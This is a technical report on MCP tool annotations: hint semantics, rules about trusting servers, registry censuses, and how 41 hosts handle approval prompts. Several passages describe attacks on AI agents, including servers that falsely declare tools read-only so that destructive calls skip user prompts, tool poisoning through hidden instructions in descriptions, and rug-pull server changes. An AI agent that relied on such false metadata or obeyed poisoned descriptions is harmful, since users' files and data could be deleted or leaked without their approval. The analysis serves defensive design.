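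### SEP-1862: a check before the call

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposed letting clients ask for hints that fit a particular call. SamMorrowDrums is the account of Sam Morrow of GitHub, who co-authored SEP-1913. His example is also a tool called `manage_files`, which has to declare `destructiveHint: true` even though its read operations are completely safe. The results he lists include unnecessary prompts and language models avoiding a tool because its hints mark it as destructive.

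Under the proposal, a call would have an extra step:

1. The server's tool list marks `manage_files` as a tool that supports resolution.
2. The model chooses the tool and the arguments, for example `action: "read"`.
3. The client sends a `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and the intended arguments. The tool doesn't run.
4. The server returns the tool's definition with hints for this operation, here `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: false`.
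5. The host decides whether to prompt the user, and the client sends the usual `tools/call`.

Servers and clients that don't support the extra step would keep working, with the static hints as a fallback. Morrow's first version returned only the annotations. A reviewer, findleyr, worried that each call might eventually need several separate checks first and suggested a single exchange, so the revised version returns the whole tool definition. That definition could later include the permissions or the cost of a call. Morrow gives an example from GitHub, where a server has to request access to private repositories in advance even if the user only wants to read public ones.

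Another reviewer, connor4312, pointed out that returning the whole definition includes the input schema again, and if that differs from the original, the arguments the client has just sent may no longer be valid. He suggested leaving out the fields that can't change. He also asked about a sentence that lets clients skip the check. Morrow explained that the check is pointless if the host wouldn't prompt the user anyway, and added that the static hints are meant to represent the worst case.

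The extra step also weakens privacy. The user should see the arguments before the server does, but with `tools/resolve` the server may receive them before the user has seen any prompt. A client could send only the `action` argument, as in Morrow's example, but it would need to know which arguments affect the hints.

For a tool with a handful of actions, the server can look up the hints in a small table. A shell server would have to predict the effect of an arbitrary command, which is easy for a command that lists a folder but nearly impossible for one that runs a downloaded script. It could return reassuring hints for a short list of known commands and worst-case hints for everything else, which would still spare users many prompts.

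Morrow opened the proposal on 21 November 2025. A maintainer agreed to sponsor it in January 2026, and it became a draft on 4 February. According to a later automated reminder, the sponsor had been inactive for 18 days. The July 2026 revision of the protocol doesn't include `tools/resolve`, and a copy of the Tool Annotations Interest Group's charter from the same month still lists SEP-1862 as a draft.

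### How the Everything server sets its hints

MCP's reference server, called Everything, exists to demonstrate the protocol's features. Until May 2026, only one of its 18 tools had annotations. The change by olaservo gave all 18 tools explicit values for all four hints. These five show the range:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get-sum` adds two numbers | true | false | true | false |
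| `trigger-long-running-operation` simulates slow work | true | false | true | false |
| `toggle-simulated-logging` switches logging on or off | false | false | false | false |
| `gzip-file-as-resource` fetches a file from a URL and stores a compressed copy | false | false | true | true |
| `trigger-sampling-request` has the host run a language model | false | false | false | true |

Under the pull request's rules, a tool is read-only if it only returns data and has no side effects. No tool counts as destructive, because none deletes or overwrites "external data". A tool is idempotent if repeated calls produce the same result and no additional effect, which excludes toggles, tools that involve the user and tools that create tasks. A tool is open-world only if it interacts with external systems.

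Two of these rules differ from the schema. The schema defines idempotence by a tool's effects and doesn't require repeated calls to return the same result. This matters for `get-env`, whose result can change when an environment variable does. Claude's automated review of the pull request used the schema's definition to defend that tool's `idempotentHint: true`. The rule on destructive tools also includes the word "external", which isn't in the schema. Under a strict reading of the schema, `toggle-simulated-logging` should have `destructiveHint: true`, because switching logging off replaces one value with another and so isn't an additive update. The maintainers' value is more sensible for users, who don't need a warning about a logging switch.

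The toggle is not idempotent. If the response to the first call is lost and the client retries, the second call returns logging to its original state.

`gzip-file-as-resource` is harder to classify. According to Claude's review, repeating a call with the same input has no further effect, because it stores the same content under the same address. As with the product price in the section on idempotence, this is true only if nobody changes the file at the URL between the two calls.

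According to the review, `trigger-long-running-operation` is a borderline case. It sends progress messages while it runs, and a second call keeps the connection busy for the same amount of time. But it makes no lasting changes, so `readOnlyHint: true` is defensible.

The pull request recommends the server to developers who want to test how their clients handle annotations, but the server's 18 tools cover only four of the ten meanings. Ten of the tools are read-only and closed, and the other eight are additive. No tool is destructive, so developers can't use the server to check that a client warns users before a destructive call. They also can no longer use it to check whether a client applies the defaults, because every tool now has all four hints. Previously, 17 tools had no annotations, which made this check possible, presumably by accident.

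### What the cautious defaults cost

The Everything server shows how much annotations can reduce prompting under the default values. Before the change, a host that trusts the server and prompts before any tool it can't assume to be read-only would have prompted for 17 of the 18 tools, including the one that adds two numbers. It would now prompt for eight. If the host prompted only before possibly destructive tools, the number would have fallen from 17 to zero.

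Server authors' reward for adding hints depends on hosts applying the defaults. According to the blog post, clients vary in how strictly they do this, and coverage is uneven because the hints were made optional to keep the barrier low for server authors. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, about a quarter of tools had no annotations. A host that follows the schema has to ask the user about all of these tools, and users may blame the host for interruptions that the server's author caused. This gives the host's developers a reason to ignore the defaults, and once enough hosts do, authors gain little by adding hints.

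Frequent prompts also weaken the protection, because users stop reading them. In access control, refusing by default is safe because access stays blocked until somebody grants it, but here an impatient user can grant it with one click.

The defaults are still the right choice for a client that knows nothing about a tool, since under optimistic defaults a tool whose developer forgot a hint could delete files without a prompt. A host can reduce the extra prompts by treating omitted hints differently from explicit ones. For example, it could ask once per session about a tool whose hints are missing, and before every call to a tool with an explicit `destructiveHint: true`. The specification allows this, but this approach would give the developer of a deletion tool a reason to omit the hint, because setting it accurately would cause more prompts. Setting `readOnlyHint: true`, accurately or not,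 would still be the most effective way to avoid prompts, so a host has to trust the server before it relies on a hint that a tool is safe.

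## The rule that hints are untrusted

MCP addresses false hints with a rule about whose hints a client may trust. The wording of this rule differs between the official documents.

### What the rule requires

The current Model Context Protocol tools page states that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The schema instead has the sentence "Clients should never make tool use decisions based on ToolAnnotations received from untrusted servers", which also appears in Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for TypeScript programmers.

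Only the tools page makes this a requirement. In the Model Context Protocol specification, words such as "must" and "should" have their defined meanings only in capitals, so the schema's "should never" is strongly worded advice. The statement on the specification's overview page that annotations "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server" is also advice.

The tools page's requirement is about whether a client *considers* hints untrusted, while the schema's comment is about what a client *does*. Suppose a host skips the prompt for every tool with `readOnlyHint: true`, no matter who runs the server. That clearly goes against the schema's comment, and it probably breaks the tools page's rule too, since acting on a claim normally means trusting it. But the host's developer could reply that the host does consider the hint untrusted and takes the risk anyway, since the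 specification only recommends prompts. An outside tester can observe the host's decisions but not whether it considers the hint untrusted.

Older official documentation gave a different rule. *Add documentation for tool annotations* says that clients should never make security-critical decisions "based solely on annotations". This sentence doesn't distinguish between trusted and untrusted servers, and the word "solely" implies that a client may consider annotations from either, along with other evidence, when making such decisions.

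| | Hints from an untrusted server | Hints from a trusted server |
|---|---|---|
| Schema comment | No tool-use decision should rest on them | No restriction |
| 2025 documentation | May be one reason among several | Should never be the only reason for a security-critical decision |

The older sentence is therefore looser about untrusted servers and stricter about trusted ones. A host that lets a well-known company's tool run without asking the user, only because `readOnlyHint` is true, follows the schema's comment but arguably not the older advice. The stricter advice is useful because a trustworthy company can still make mistakes. The documentation was inconsistent, though, because its introduction to the same topic omitted "solely" and advised against relying on hints for security decisions at all.

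### Nobody defines a trusted server

Neither the current tools page nor the overview defines "trusted server" or describes how a client could establish trust. The overview's sentence also appears in the revision of 26 March 2025 (copy hosted by Glama, 2025) and in the Model Context Protocol overview of November 2025. The Model Context Protocol tools page of that revision has the same "MUST" as today's. None of these passages defines the term.

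Each host's developers therefore have to decide which servers to trust, and the easy criteria are poor. A server's name is poor evidence because the server chooses it, and the tools page warns that two servers may have the same name. According to the maintainers, most clients trust every installed server equally. But a client receives hints only from servers that somebody has connected to it, so under this criterion the rule would exclude almost no servers.

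Popularity isn't a much better reason to trust a server's hints. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from MCP's official registry for security weaknesses and found practically no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of findings (ρ = 0.008). Among servers of similar size and age, the more popular ones did somewhat better. But stars, size, age, maintenance and licensing together did little to predict which servers had serious weaknesses. Only 56% of a hand-checked sample of the scanner's findings were real, and such noise can hide a correlation. Even so, a host's developer would need a better reason than stars to believe an unknown server's hints.

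Ownership is a more solid criterion. The maintainers give the example of a company that runs its own servers behind a login and can base policy on their hints, whereas hints from a random server on the internet are "informational at best". Most servers people install are somewhere in between, such as one from a software company they already pay.

The rule also assumes that the server's operator wrote the hints. Some proxies combine tools from several servers and offer them through a single server. If a company trusts its own proxy, the hints come from a trusted server, even though strangers may have written them. A literal reading of the tools page would then let the client rely on them.

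### The dispute of 2025

When Basil Hosmer proposed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed in the review that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display name, and especially the ones about what a tool does.

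According to the Model Context Protocol blog post of March 2026, the rule was a compromise. Under the specification, every annotation is a hint, and clients must distrust hints by default. Each client can decide how much weight to give them, based on the information it has about the server.

Hosmer's position answers the question more clearly than the compromise does. He holds that only clients with some other reason to trust the server should use its hints. The compromise lets a client give an untrusted server's hint a little weight, but doesn't say how much or for which decisions. The schema's comment is close to Hosmer's position and the tools page fits the compromise, so a host's developer can find official support for either.

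### Why reassuring values are the problem

The case for ignoring a stranger's hints depends on the cautious defaults. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. A client that honors the defaults already assumes the worst about a tool without hints.
2. For that client, a cautious value such as `destructiveHint: true` changes nothing, because it repeats the default.
3. Only the reassuring values can change what the client does. These are `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: false`, `idempotentHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false`.
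4. They always change it toward less protection, such as fewer prompts or less scrutiny of the output.
5. A dishonest developer who wants less protection will therefore set exactly these values. Doing so costs nothing, and a false value looks the same as a true one.
6. So a client with no independent reason to trust the server should treat its reassuring values as if they were missing.

Most of these steps are hard to dispute. The last one may seem too strong, but it can't be rejected just because most developers are presumably honest and even a stranger's hint is usually right. Suppose there are 1,000 tools from unknown servers. Twenty are malicious and delete files, and half of the 980 honest ones only read data. The honest developers set `readOnlyHint` correctly, and the malicious ones set it to true.

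The hint is then true for 510 tools, of which 490 are read-only. It reduces the chance that a tool modifies something from 51% to about 4%, but it also raises the chance that the tool is malicious from 2% to about 4%, because all 20 tools in this group that modify anything are attacks. A host that skips the prompt for all 510 saves users 490 pointless interruptions, but it also removes the prompt in the 20 cases where a person might have stopped the deletion.

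That trade-off may be good for tools that can only touch a scratch folder, but it isn't for a general-purpose host whose users keep their only copies of files on the same disk. The host's developer also doesn't know how many tools are malicious.

### Warnings from strangers

Step 1 is the weakest, since many clients may not honor the defaults. Suppose a host runs tools without hints without asking the user, and an unknown developer has set `destructiveHint: true` on a tool that wipes disks. If the host heeds the hint, it asks the user first. If it ignores the hint because the server is untrusted, it runs the tool without asking, and the tool wipes the disk.

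A cautious value is easier to believe because the developer has little to gain from faking it. Heeding cautious values doesn't protect against malicious developers, who won't set them, but it can prevent accidents with honest developers' tools. If a cautious value is wrong, the user only gets an unnecessary prompt.

Hosmer's advice to ignore untrusted hints is safe only for a client that applies the defaults, because such a client assumes the worst about a tool when it ignores the hints. A client that assumes the best about tools without hints would discard the only warnings it has by following the advice.

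A more sensible policy is to accept warnings from any server but reassurance only from trusted ones. The host can apply this policy to each value separately. If an unknown server describes a tool as read-only and open-world, the host can ignore "read-only" and act on "open-world". The tools page allows this, since a host can distrust a server and still heed its warnings. The schema's comment, taken literally, does not, because responding to a warning by asking the user is also a decision about tool use. The comment was probably meant to cover only reassuring values.

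### When the developer lies

A hint may be false because the developer lied or made a mistake, or because the server has changed since somebody approved it. The word "untrusted" covers all three cases, but they call for different precautions.

To explain the rule, the maintainers give the example of a server that falsely declares `readOnlyHint: true` and deletes the user's files anyway. Knowing who runs the server helps in judging this risk, because a company with a reputation and paying customers has a lot to lose by lying.

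It is hard to say how common deliberately false hints are. Kraishan looked for a related kind of deception called *tool poisoning*, where a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model, and found none in the 14,353 servers. This suggests that the true rate of poisoning the scanner can detect is probably below 0.03%. That is mildly encouraging, but the scanner matched suspicious wording and would miss disguised instructions. It couldn't have detected a false hint at all, because `readOnlyHint: true` contains no suspicious wording. Finding a false hint requires comparing it with the tool's code or behavior. If a remote server's code isn't public, outsiders can only check the hint against the tool's behavior.

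### When an honest developer is wrong

Mistakes are better documented, though for descriptions rather than hints. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, a program collected the name, the input schema, the description and the code that runs when a model calls the tool, including helper functions up to three levels down.

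A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared the description with the code. Models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so the researchers asked it once whether the two matched and once whether they didn't. If the answers conflicted, a third query asked the model to weigh the reasons for both. On 400 tools that the researchers checked by hand, the model found fewer than half of the real mismatches when asked only the first question. When asked only the second, it found all of them but raised many false alarms.

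The program flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total, and 35% of servers had at least one flagged tool. Excluding the 2,170 tools with no description to check, the share of tools flagged was 11.2%.

The true share may be a little higher. In the hand-checked sample, 8 of the 200 flagged tools were false alarms, and 5 of the 200 cleared tools had a mismatch. Shi and colleagues calculate from this that the program finds 97% of mismatches. But in the full dataset, cleared tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If 5 in 200 cleared tools there also have a mismatch, the program missed roughly 380 tools and found only about 83% of the mismatches. About 13% of tools with a description would then have one.

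Shi and colleagues didn't examine the hints, so none of these figures is an error rate for `readOnlyHint` or the others. Many of the mismatches wouldn't make a hint wrong. The most common kind, at 35%, was a description that overstated what the code does. A tool described as searching local and cloud files is still read-only if it searches only local ones. Another tool was described as giving weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates, and the correct hints would probably be the same for either task.

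Undeclared side effects are more relevant. They made up about a quarter of the flagged cases, or just under 3% of the tools with a description. One tool was described as converting a PDF locally but uploaded it to an outside service, so `openWorldHint: false` would be wrong. Another was described as running SQL queries "safely" on a salary database, but it accepted any query and saved the changes. A developer who believed that description could easily have set `readOnlyHint: true`.

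A trading tool shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from a lie. According to its description, users had to approve each order in a confirmation prompt, but the code submitted the order immediately. The developer may have wanted to deceive people, or may have written the description first and never built the prompt, but in both cases the order goes through without the user's approval.

Knowing who runs the server doesn't help much with mistakes. A client that relies on a hint needs the developer to be both honest and careful, and the specification's "trusted" doesn't distinguish between the two. Errors tend to cluster by server. In the study, 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the flagged tools, so one wrong description is a reason to doubt the rest of that server's definitions, probably including its hints.

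### When the server changes after approval

A user approves a server as it is on that day. In security discussions, a *rug pull* is an attack in which a harmless server turns hostile after people have come to trust it.

Kraishan's census measured how often servers change. It covered all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. For these, he compared the description, software packages and remote server addresses in each version with those in the next.

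| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change in description, packages or addresses | 51.1% |
| A silent change | 40.6% |
| The remote address moved to a different host computer | 4.2% |

A change counts as silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. This includes harmless edits, because every rewritten description counts, even if the developer only fixed a typo. Rewritten descriptions affected 36% of the servers and so account for most of the silent changes.

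The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more worrying. An application that already uses one of them may start sending its requests to another machine, and the protocol doesn't notify anyone. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither a client nor the registry's operators could tell a migration from a takeover. Half of the servers that changed at all did so on the day of their first release.

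The census didn't measure hints either, because none of the 72,606 version records in the registry contains a tool definition. A developer could change `readOnlyHint` from false to true in a new version, and the registry wouldn't show it. The figures may therefore understate how much servers change, even if they overstate how much of that change matters.

A client can detect some changes itself. In April 2025, Willison called on clients to show users tool descriptions at the start and alert them if the descriptions change. The same precaution would work for hints. If a user has permanently allowed a tool and its `destructiveHint` later changes, the client could cancel the permission and ask again.

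This fails if the developer changes the code but not the definition. Suppose a file-reading tool is accurately marked as read-only, and a later version also uploads what it reads. The client compares the old and new definitions and finds no difference. Kraishan recommends that clients record the host address and a digital fingerprint of the software package on first use, and tell the user if either one changes. The fingerprint would reveal new code in a server that runs on the user's computer. With a remote server, the operator can replace the code without changing the address, and the client has no package to fingerprint.

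### Whether hints have any place in security

Some critics conclude that annotations are a distraction, because nobody enforces a hint and a tool's author shouldn't set its permissions. The host can instead impose limits that work just as well if every hint is false. For example, it can run a document converter without network access, restrict a code formatter to the source folder, or create a fresh environment for each call and delete it afterward.

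In their March 2026 post, the maintainers agree that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do. They advise client developers to rely on such controls for safety guarantees and to use untrusted hints only to inform the user.

The maintainers defend a more modest role for hints. Hints from trusted servers can help decide when to ask for confirmation. They can also be one input to a *policy engine*, software that checks each call against a company's rules, such as a ban on destructive tools without approval. The maintainers argue that the hints needn't be perfectly reliable if the engine also uses other signals. That is reasonable when the other signals are good. If a tool called `delete_file` is marked read-only, the contradiction alone is a reason to block it. But if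 the hint is the only information about a tool, the engine has nothing to check it against.

The critics are right about servers that run on the user's own computer. A remote server runs on someone else's computer, where the user's host can't restrict it. If a customer database runs on its vendor's servers, the host can control only what it sends, including the access rights that come with the request. A read-only access token would prevent deletions regardless of the hints, if the vendor enforces the token's limits.

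Sandboxes also don't prevent bad uses of permitted actions. An assistant that is allowed to send email can send the wrong email even if the sandbox works perfectly. Somebody has to choose which actions need a person's approval, and hints from a server with a good record are an easy way to make a first selection.

This may explain why MCP's users disagree about annotations. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer sandboxes, while companies want more annotations than the protocol offers. A sandboxed coding agent that works overnight has nobody to answer a prompt, but a bank with 5,000 employees using the same assistant needs a way to write rules for it.

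### Does it need trust to be useful?

The post offers a tentative list of questions for judging proposed annotations, and two of them come directly from the dispute over trust. One is whether an annotation needs trust to be useful. The maintainers answer it for `readOnlyHint`, which they consider unusable from an untrusted server, because skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the client believes the hint. They don't work through the other three. The answer depends on the value as well as the hint:

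| Hint | Reassuring value from a stranger | Cautious value from a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Can't justify skipping a prompt | Adds a prompt if the client ignores the defaults |
| `destructiveHint` | Can't justify dropping a warning | Supports a more specific warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Can't rule out a duplicate | Stops a client that retries by default |
| `openWorldHint` | Can't justify less scrutiny | Supports a check of the output |

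`idempotentHint` is unusual because a dishonest developer gains little by faking it. A client considers a retry only after it has sent the call once, and a malicious payment server can already pay twice on that first call. The main danger is that an honest developer sets the hint without testing a repeated call. So relying on this hint requires trusting the developer's competence more than their honesty.

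`openWorldHint: false` is even less useful than the table suggests when the server's operator is unknown. If that operator runs the server remotely, they receive the user's data as soon as the client sends the call, and they also supply the text of the result. The host should check the output regardless of the hint.

### Is it a hint or a contract?

The maintainers also ask whether a proposed annotation is a hint, which informs a decision, or a contract, which somebody enforces. A good hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation is useful only when it's true, they say, the person proposing it is asking for a contract, which belongs in the authorization system or in the software that runs the tool.

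`readOnlyHint: true` can pass this test when judged over many calls, although skipping a prompt for any one call is safe only if the tool really is read-only. Suppose a trusted company's read-only hints are right for 99 of 100 tools, and the hundredth updates a "last viewed" date. A host that believes all the hints spares its users many prompts and does little harm. If the hundredth tool might erase medical records, the host needs a guarantee for that tool, such as a read-only database account. The same hint can be good enough for one decision and not for another, so the maintainers' question applies as much to what a client does with an annotation as to the annotation itself.

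### A hint about trust

One of the open proposals in March 2026, SEP-1487, would add an annotation called `trustedHint`. The blog post names it but doesn't explain it. The name suggests a yes/no value that a server would use to declare itself, or one of its tools, trusted.

If that is what it means, the proposal is circular. `trustedHint` would itself be an annotation, so a client would have to consider it untrusted unless it came from a server the client already trusted, and then `trustedHint: true` would add nothing. A dishonest developer would also set it to `true`. Only `false` could be useful, for instance to warn that a tool's results contain text from strangers, but `unsafeOutputHint` would presumably cover that.

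A statement about trust is more useful when it comes from someone other than the server's developer. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* suggests that a curated registry could check the hints against the source code, for example to confirm that a tool with `readOnlyHint: true` doesn't write anything outside itself. A company could then use the registry's hints in its policies as verified facts. Stacklok sells software for running MCP servers, so it has an interest in this answer, but the idea does address the circularity.

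Registry review would also catch many honest mistakes, since reviewers would compare each hint with the code, much as Shi and colleagues did with descriptions. Changes are harder to handle because the registry would have to repeat the check for every version. For a remote server, it would also need some assurance that the operator runs the code it reviewed. Kraishan could obtain source code for only two thirds of the servers in the official registry. The official registry would also have to start storing tool definitions before anyone could verify the hints in them.

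## What servers declare and what applications do with it

A hint has an effect only if a server sends it and a host acts on it. Several studies measured one of these steps in 2026. Hints are fairly common, though often for reasons that have little to do with the individual tool, and very few hosts use them by default.

### Hints in the official registry

Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of MCP's official registry on 27 July 2026 and found 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded about half because these had no remote address and would have had to be installed and run before their tool lists could be read. They sent a `tools/list` request to the other 9,234 without logging in. Nearly half of these failed to connect, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so their data show what servers declare but not whether the declarations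 are true.

A single publisher, Pipeworx, runs 1,274 of those servers and supplies 45% of the tools, every one of them with all four hints.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| A `destructiveHint` that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
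| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The second column is the better guide to how many developers set hints. Neither column shows what a typical user's host receives, because a tool nobody has called counts as much as a popular one.

The last two rows hardly depend on Pipeworx. About two thirds of all tools have a `destructiveHint`, but most of those are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. That leaves 12.9% of all tools with a meaningful hint. Roughly three quarters of these set it to `false`, the value that can spare the user a warning.

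Only 3% of tools are declared destructive, seemingly in large part because many destructive tools go undeclared. Yao and colleagues had every tool in 40 server repositories listed and classified, and 319 of the 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 3%, because their definition is broader than the schema's and the repositories aren't the servers in the census. But they also estimate that 70% of destructive tools (95% interval 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive hint nor any confirmation step in the server. The missing hints matter little to a client that applies the defaults, because it treats a missing `destructiveHint` as true.

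### Values that nobody chose

The table's figures imply that about four fifths of Pipeworx's tools have the same signature. These values may all be correct, since a publisher of thousands of online lookups would want exactly those, but a template can supply them without anyone checking each tool.

Templates are one of several ways a hint can get a value without anyone deciding on it. StackOne computes `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` from each action's declared effects. Somebody classified those effects, so the values reflect some thought about the action, but nobody had to choose each hint separately. Some software libraries fill in the defaults. OpenAI's directory, discussed below, requires an explicit `destructiveHint` even on read-only tools. That rule may account for some of the meaningless values in the census, although Pipeworx accounts for more.

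Some servers also appear to choose hints for individual tools. Of the servers that have several tools and send any hints, 77% use more than one signature. On the median server that sends hints, the most common signature covers 79% of the tools, so a server with ten tools might have eight with the same hints and two that differ. A `destructiveHint: true` on one of those two is fairly good evidence that a person, or at least a rule, singled out that tool.

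### A random draw of local servers

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, looked at the part of the registry that the census left out. He drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 that users install from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and run on their own computers. He started each server once, without credentials or repairs. Only 195 completed the opening exchange with the client, while 150 failed at that point and 53 needed credentials.

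The 195 working servers had 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of those had no hints. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had none. No server had hints on only some of its tools, but Afsar does not rule out such servers. Even with none found among 194, they could make up as much as about 1.5% of the population, and an earlier run of his study had found four.

This fits the mixed signatures in the census. A developer or their toolkit either supplies hints for the whole server or doesn't, and the values of any supplied hints can differ from tool to tool.

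Afsar found that 58.8% of tools had no hints, while the census found 26.0%. Much of the gap comes from Pipeworx. Without it, the census figure is 47.2%, about 12 percentage points below Afsar's.

Some of the rest could be chance. Servers annotate either all their tools or none, so the effective sample is 194 servers, and a few large ones strongly affect the rate. One server in the sample has 300 tools, or 11% of the total. Dropping it would raise the rate to 66% if its tools have no hints, or lower it to 54% if they do.

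The two studies also cover different populations. Companies that host remote servers may want a listing in a commercial directory that requires hints, while someone who uploads a small npm package has no such reason to set them. This is a guess, since neither study asked developers why they set hints. Both studies also miss servers that didn't respond, which might be less carefully maintained.

Afsar also ran the same program on 24 hand-picked, well-known servers. Sixteen started, and 41.5% of their tools lacked hints, a smaller share than in the earlier sample. A host developer who tests only against popular servers will therefore underestimate how often the defaults apply.

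### What 41 hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 are applications and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), toolkits that programmers build into their own applications. An AI coding agent read each host's source code and traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation. A second agent from another vendor repeated this for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for all of them.

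| Default for an ordinary tool call | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Prompts the user | 7 |
| Decides from the hints | 1 |
| A language model decides | 1 |
| No approval step | 32 |

The 32 hosts without an approval step include all 16 SDKs. An SDK's makers can reasonably leave approval to whoever builds the finished application, and 12 of the 16 offer an option or a hook for it. It is more significant that 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, LibreChat and n8n, also have no approval step. A separate count by Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, cited by Yao and colleagues, found a step that blocks the call in 37% of MCP client applications on GitHub, so the result isn't limited to these 25.

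In 39 of the 41 hosts, `destructiveHint: true` did not change whether the host prompted the user. Some of these hosts prompt regardless, and the others ignore the hint. The exceptions are Codex CLI, which uses the hints to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code, which leaves the decision to a language model.

The researchers also connected some of the hosts to a small test server whose `delete_note` tool had a destructive hint, and asked them to delete an old draft. The application opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without an approval prompt. Crush and Codex CLI showed an approval dialog first, and cancelling it prevented the call. When Codex CLI ran without a user present, it blocked the call because nobody could approve it.

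Confirmation prompts may be the most common use of annotations, as a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog said, but even this use is rare. According to the post, no client let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints in the approval prompt.

### The rules in Codex CLI and VS Code

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, runs a tool call without prompting the user only if the tool's hints mark it as non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. It therefore prompts before any call to a tool without hints.

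VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, prompts the user by default before running a tool, but skips the prompt if the tool is marked read-only or its server runs in a sandbox. The table below leaves out the sandbox exception. Its three tools have the annotation values that the schema's literal wording calls for.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world | Codex CLI | VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
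| `fetch_page` | true | false | true | Runs | Runs |
| `send_email` | false | false | true | Prompts | Prompts |
| `append_to_file` | false | false | false | Runs | Prompts |

The email example shows the advantage of using two hints together. An accurate `destructiveHint: false` would remove the warning in a host that checked only that hint, but Codex CLI still prompts because of the open-world hint. This protection disappears if the developer of a company mail tool considers the company's server a closed domain and sets `openWorldHint: false`. The two hosts differ on `append_to_file`. Codex CLI skips the prompt there, which reduces interruptions but leaves a small risk of unwanted text in a local file.

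Both rules allow read-only tools, even open-world ones, so neither stops `fetch_page`, the tool that leaked the salary in the earlier example. Users of either program still need some other protection against data theft.

Codex also handles contradictory hints sensibly. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a call to a tool with a destructive annotation always requires approval, even if the tool is also marked read-only. Under the schema, that tool would count as read-only. By default the user approves or rejects the call, but the user can delegate these requests to a second AI agent, in which case a call can be approved without a person seeing it.

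As the study describes them, the two rules don't depend on who runs the server, so a false `readOnlyHint: true` from a stranger would presumably remove the prompt just as an accurate one from a trusted company does.

Some closed-source applications use hints too. According to Anthropic's published review criteria for developers, Claude can run read-only tools without confirming each call, but always prompts for destructive ones. ChatGPT has been less predictable. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complain that ChatGPT labels their tools as "write" and asks for permission every time, even though `readOnlyHint` is true. A few forum posts can't establish how common this is, and an unnecessary prompt is safer than a missing one. But developers have less reason to set accurate hints if they get no benefit from them.

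### What would happen if hosts honored the defaults

To see how servers and applications work together, Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools from the registry with each of the 25 applications and determined whether a person must approve each call under default settings. They weighted the tools to correct for uneven sampling and weighted all applications equally.

In 60.7% of pairs, nobody has to approve the call. This is close to the share of applications without an approval step (16 of 25, or 64%), because servers rarely ask for confirmation themselves. Even when a server does ask, the request may not reach the user. One database server in the registry has a `drop-database` tool that asks the user for confirmation through the host application. If the host can't relay the request, the tool deletes the database anyway. Cline doesn't relay such requests or prompt before MCP calls,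 so calling the tool from Cline would delete the database without warning the user.

The 60.7% figure also depends on which applications are counted. Adding seven closed-source ones, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%. A drop of roughly that size would result if almost none of the seven let a destructive call through without approval, though the researchers relied on documentation, not source code, to determine how these seven behave.

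They then calculated the effect of three changes:

| Change | Destructive pairs without approval | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | Slightly more prompts |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | Many more prompts |
| Destructive tools refuse to run unless a person has answered | 0% | 71% of destructive pairs end in a refusal |

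The schema's defaults imply that a host should prompt before every tool that isn't marked read-only or non-destructive. This works well because most destructive tools have neither marking, so they trigger the prompt. Requiring servers to refuse destructive calls unless the user confirms would often prevent users from deleting files they wanted to delete, because most hosts can't relay the server's request for confirmation. Some tools would refuse even after the user had approved the call in the host's prompt, because the server doesn't receive that approval.

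Prompting for more tools would also mean more prompts for harmless ones. The researchers had selected their tools with a filter that looks for signs of danger, such as a name containing "delete" or "execute", and some of the selected tools turned out to be harmless. When these harmless tools are paired with applications, the user currently has to approve a call in 32.5% of the pairs. If every application prompted unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive, that share would rise to 82.6%, because most of the harmless tools also lack these hints.

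This rate doesn't apply to harmless tools in general, since the filter would rarely select a tool called `list_files`. The census gives a rough lower bound for all tools, because the 26% without any hints (47% excluding Pipeworx) would all get a prompt. The study also counts pairs, not calls, so a user who can permanently allow a tool after the first prompt would see far fewer prompts than these shares suggest.

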